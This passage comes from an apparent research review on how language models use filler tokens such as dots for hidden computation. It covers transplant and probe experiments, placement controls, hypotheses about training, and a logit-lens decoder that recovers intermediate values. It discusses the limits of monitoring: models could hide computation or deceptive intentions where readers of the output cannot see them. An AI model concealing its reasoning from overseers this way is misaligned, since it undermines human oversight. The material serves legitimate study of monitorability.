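Their results for the same model look more like computation on another task, counting the variables in a piece of code. Animal names helped a lot as filler, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from the average hidden state across the filler. At layer 75 of 94, it was right 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers. A probe reached 56% without filler, and guessing would get 20%. The answer is therefore easier to extract with animal names, but the model may not extract it this way.

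Baherwani and colleagues also copied the hidden states for animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, varying the layer at which they copied. Copying at any of the layers they report up to layer 30 recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy. The share fell to 54% at layer 50, and from layer 70 on there was no benefit. They conclude that the benefit begins in the early layers. However, copying the states at layer 0 is nearly the same as replacing the words themselves, so the recovery there is unsurprising. The decline is more informative because it suggests that, between roughly layers 30 and 70, the answer position collects whatever the animal names contribute.

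The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty animal names followed by 50 Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. Nobody seems to have tried the mask on this task, or on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the two models where the transplants worked.

### Shifted activations

In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism that needs no computation at the extra tokens. They inserted long rows of symbols, such as slashes, between the instructions and the question. The models then wrote out their solutions as usual.

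The idea is that the slashes take a small share of attention from the real words. Suppose a position gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two words. If a row of slashes draws 20% of the attention, these fall to 0.60 and 0.20. The result of attention becomes

new output = λ · old output + b,

where λ is 0.8 in this example and b is what the slashes contribute. Since all the slashes are alike, b is about the same everywhere and carries no information about the problem. Shi and colleagues found that this shift leaves fewer activations near zero in the first layer's feedforward network. They suspect that this helps because numbers and operators have an unusually large share of such weak activations.

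To test this, they left out the slashes and pushed some of the near-zero activations away from zero by random amounts. On MATH-500, the change had about the same effect as the slashes:

| Model | Unchanged | With slashes or similar | With edited activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

These gains amount to 5 to 14 problems out of 500. Shi and colleagues also report that the effect of the slashes depends heavily on their number and position. The experiment shows that similar gains are possible without extra tokens, but not that the gains with and without extra tokens have the same cause.

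This mechanism fits the masked result for Qwen3-235B, where constant filler states still helped, but it fits the gains of other models less well. Shi and colleagues put their symbols before the question, so the symbols could alter the hidden states of the question's words, which filler after the question can't do.

### Where the filler stands

Comparing filler placed before the question with filler placed after it therefore helps to separate the explanations. A model can't use filler before the question to work on it, but any effect of prompt length, or of constant symbols on how the model processes the question's words, should still appear with the filler in that position.

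Baherwani and colleagues tried both placements with Claude Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler:

| Condition | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Filler before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |
| Filler after the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| Filler after the question, not mentioned in the instructions | 80.8% | 51.7% |

The small changes from filler before the question could be chance. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 didn't gain from that placement either. The last row matches Greenblatt's checks on competition problems, where announcing filler without supplying it had no effect. Calling the filler "distractor tokens" instead of extra space to process the problem also made no difference.

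These controls make it unlikely that Opus 4.5 gains from an encouraging prompt, a longer prompt or altered hidden states in the question. They don't rule out an effect at the answer position, which has a row of constant tokens between it and the question. Masking could test this, but only Anthropic has access to the model's attention.

The evidence that models compute at the filler positions is strongest for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and indirect for Claude. Qwen3-235B's gains on multiplication seem to have a different cause, so a filler gain in a new model may not come from hidden work on the problem.

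### How models could have learned this

Pfau and colleagues concluded that transformers need specific, dense supervision to learn to use filler. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are not known to have had such training. Neither model had reinforcement learning for written reasoning, so that can't be the source of their ability to use filler either. Kimi K2.5 did have this reinforcement learning, and its hidden states show the same arrangement of facts and sums.

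#### Parallel structure in ordinary text

Pfau and colleagues left open the possibility that pretraining text contains the supervision needed to learn to compute with filler tokens. If it does, a model could learn to compute several things at once during stretches of predictable words.

If so, the ability should already exist before post-training. It should be strongest on problems whose parts often appear side by side in ordinary text, and weak when each step depends on the previous one. The large gains on systems of equations don't fit this prediction well, because those problems are short chains of dependent steps.

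Training on text that contains filler is probably not enough to teach a model to compute with it. *The Temporal Residual* trained an ordinary language model on two billion tokens of reasoning in which filler replaced 25 to 90% of each solution. The model's accuracy fell by 1.7 points when it was later given 1,024 filler tokens before its answer. This was a single training run, much smaller than pretraining.

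#### Scale

Larger models might learn from weaker hints. In the discussion of *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, one commenter suggested that GPT-4 might be just big enough to have learned to use filler during pretraining. Another doubted this because Claude 2 was not far behind GPT-4 in ability and gained nothing from filler.

This hypothesis predicts that if models of different sizes train on the same text, only the larger ones will gain from filler tokens. The models compared so far differ in data and design as well as size. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with a trillion, both gained on several tasks, while Qwen 3 480B gained on only one. Size may be necessary, but it doesn't explain what the models learned or from which examples.

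#### Spreading out a single pass

The models may run the computation that normally produces an immediate answer, but spread it over more positions. If so, they didn't have to learn a new method.

Brauer and colleagues found signs of this when they compared three ways of solving systems of equations, using 500 problems for each. In the earlier example that starts from ab = 51, the successive values are 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164.

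- With an immediate answer, the values appear at the answer position, the early ones in lower layers and the final ones in higher layers.
- With 25 dots, they appear in the same order of layers but across the dots.
- With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it.

The computation therefore looks more like an immediate answer spread across the dots than like written reasoning done silently. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task and doesn't prove that the algorithms differ.

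This hypothesis would explain why dense supervision of filler wasn't necessary. Text often has an answer soon after a question, so pretraining already teaches models to compute answers in a single pass. The same weights run at every position, and a dot after the question is much like the answer position because the whole question is visible and the answer is still to come. The small 3SUM networks, by contrast, started with random weights and could barely solve lists of 12 when answering immediately, so they had no working computation to spread across the filler positions.

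It predicts that filler will help most with problems a model can sometimes answer immediately, and won't let the model handle much longer chains of steps. That agrees with the results on questions with four lookups, which stayed near chance. It also predicts that the choice of filler matters little as long as the filler doesn't disrupt the model, which is what Brauer and colleagues found for dots, counting and the alphabet.

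But repetition alone can't explain what the dots hold, because the two atomic numbers appear mostly at different dots. If every dot ran the same computation, all of them should hold the same values. Something must distinguish the dots, perhaps their positions or what the model has already stored at earlier ones.

A reader of the Redwood Research blog suggested that repeating a question might help with chains of facts because the model makes many unreliable attempts in parallel, and the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. This would explain gains on sequential problems without added depth. If filler worked the same way, useful information should be spread widely across the filler positions, but on the two-fact task 41 of the 53 positions contributed almost nothing about the first number. The reader also suggested that repetition makes the task more salient, but this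 applies less to filler because dots don't restate the task.

More than one of these hypotheses could be true. Researchers could compare them by training models of several sizes on the same text and repeating the transplants on checkpoints saved during training. If filler spreads out existing computation, it should start to help with each kind of problem soon after the model begins to solve that kind when answering immediately. If the gains depend on parallel examples, adding or removing such text should change them even when accuracy on immediate answers stays the same.

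### Recovering the hidden steps

Someone who reads only a model's output can't see this computation, because the dots are the same for every problem. Readers also can't rely on dots as a sign that it's happening, since "lorem ipsum" text works about as well as dots for Opus 4.5. People with access to the hidden states can see more of it, at least on simple tasks.

Brauer and colleagues built a decoder that needs no training and no knowledge of the correct values. It applies the logit lens to every filler position in the upper half of the network. For each token, it subtracts the average probability across all problems, which removes tokens that always rank high, such as formatting tokens. It then adds up the scores and keeps the 50 highest-ranked tokens. A separate language model, the judge, can then guess from this list what the original model was working on. The judge doesn't see the question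 or the answer, but its instructions include hints, such as to look for two numbers.

The table shows how often the hidden value was among the first two candidates, for problems the model answered correctly. On the two-fact task, both facts had to be among the first two candidates.

| Task | Model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
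| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a fact | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a fact | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

When the judges received the list from a different problem, their accuracy fell to about 1%, so they weren't just guessing typical values. With the words removed from the list, Sonnet did no better on the two-fact task than the decoder alone. With the two correct numbers replaced by random ones, Sonnet still named both correct numbers in 39% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2. In these cases it must have worked out the numbers from other clues, such as the names of the elements, although Brauer and colleagues describe the judge as selecting among candidates in the list. Those clues also come from the hidden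 states, but the judge's own knowledge of chemistry contributes to its score. The systems of equations offer no such clues, and the judges added almost nothing to the decoder's results on them.

For systems of equations, when the top-ranked number wasn't the variable the researchers were looking for, it was the next value in the calculation 67% of the time and unrelated to the problem only 5% of the time.

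In all these tasks, each intermediate step is a single number or name, but a goal or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any token. The logit lens also can't detect information stored in directions that don't affect the ranking of tokens. A model trained to hide its computation might also not leave readable values. Using the logit lens requires full access to the hidden states, so outsiders can't apply it to Claude, Gemini or GPT.

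Current models still depend heavily on written text for long reasoning. He and colleagues replaced the written steps of open-weight models with filler, as they had with their own small networks, and accuracy again fell to the baseline for every model. It fell this far even on addition modulo 60, so the result shows how much these models relied on their text rather than the limit of what they could do without it. On a retrieval task, the replacement lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by two percentage points at the shortest length and 80 at the longest.

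Written reasoning is thus a better guide on problems that take many dependent steps than on problems a model can nearly solve immediately, but this depends on the architecture. *The Temporal Residual* also tested a model that carries a hidden state forward from one position to the next. After the same training with filler, 1,024 filler tokens raised this model's accuracy by 10.3 points, whereas the ordinary model's accuracy had fallen. The gain disappeared when the researchers set the carried state to zero at the filler positions.
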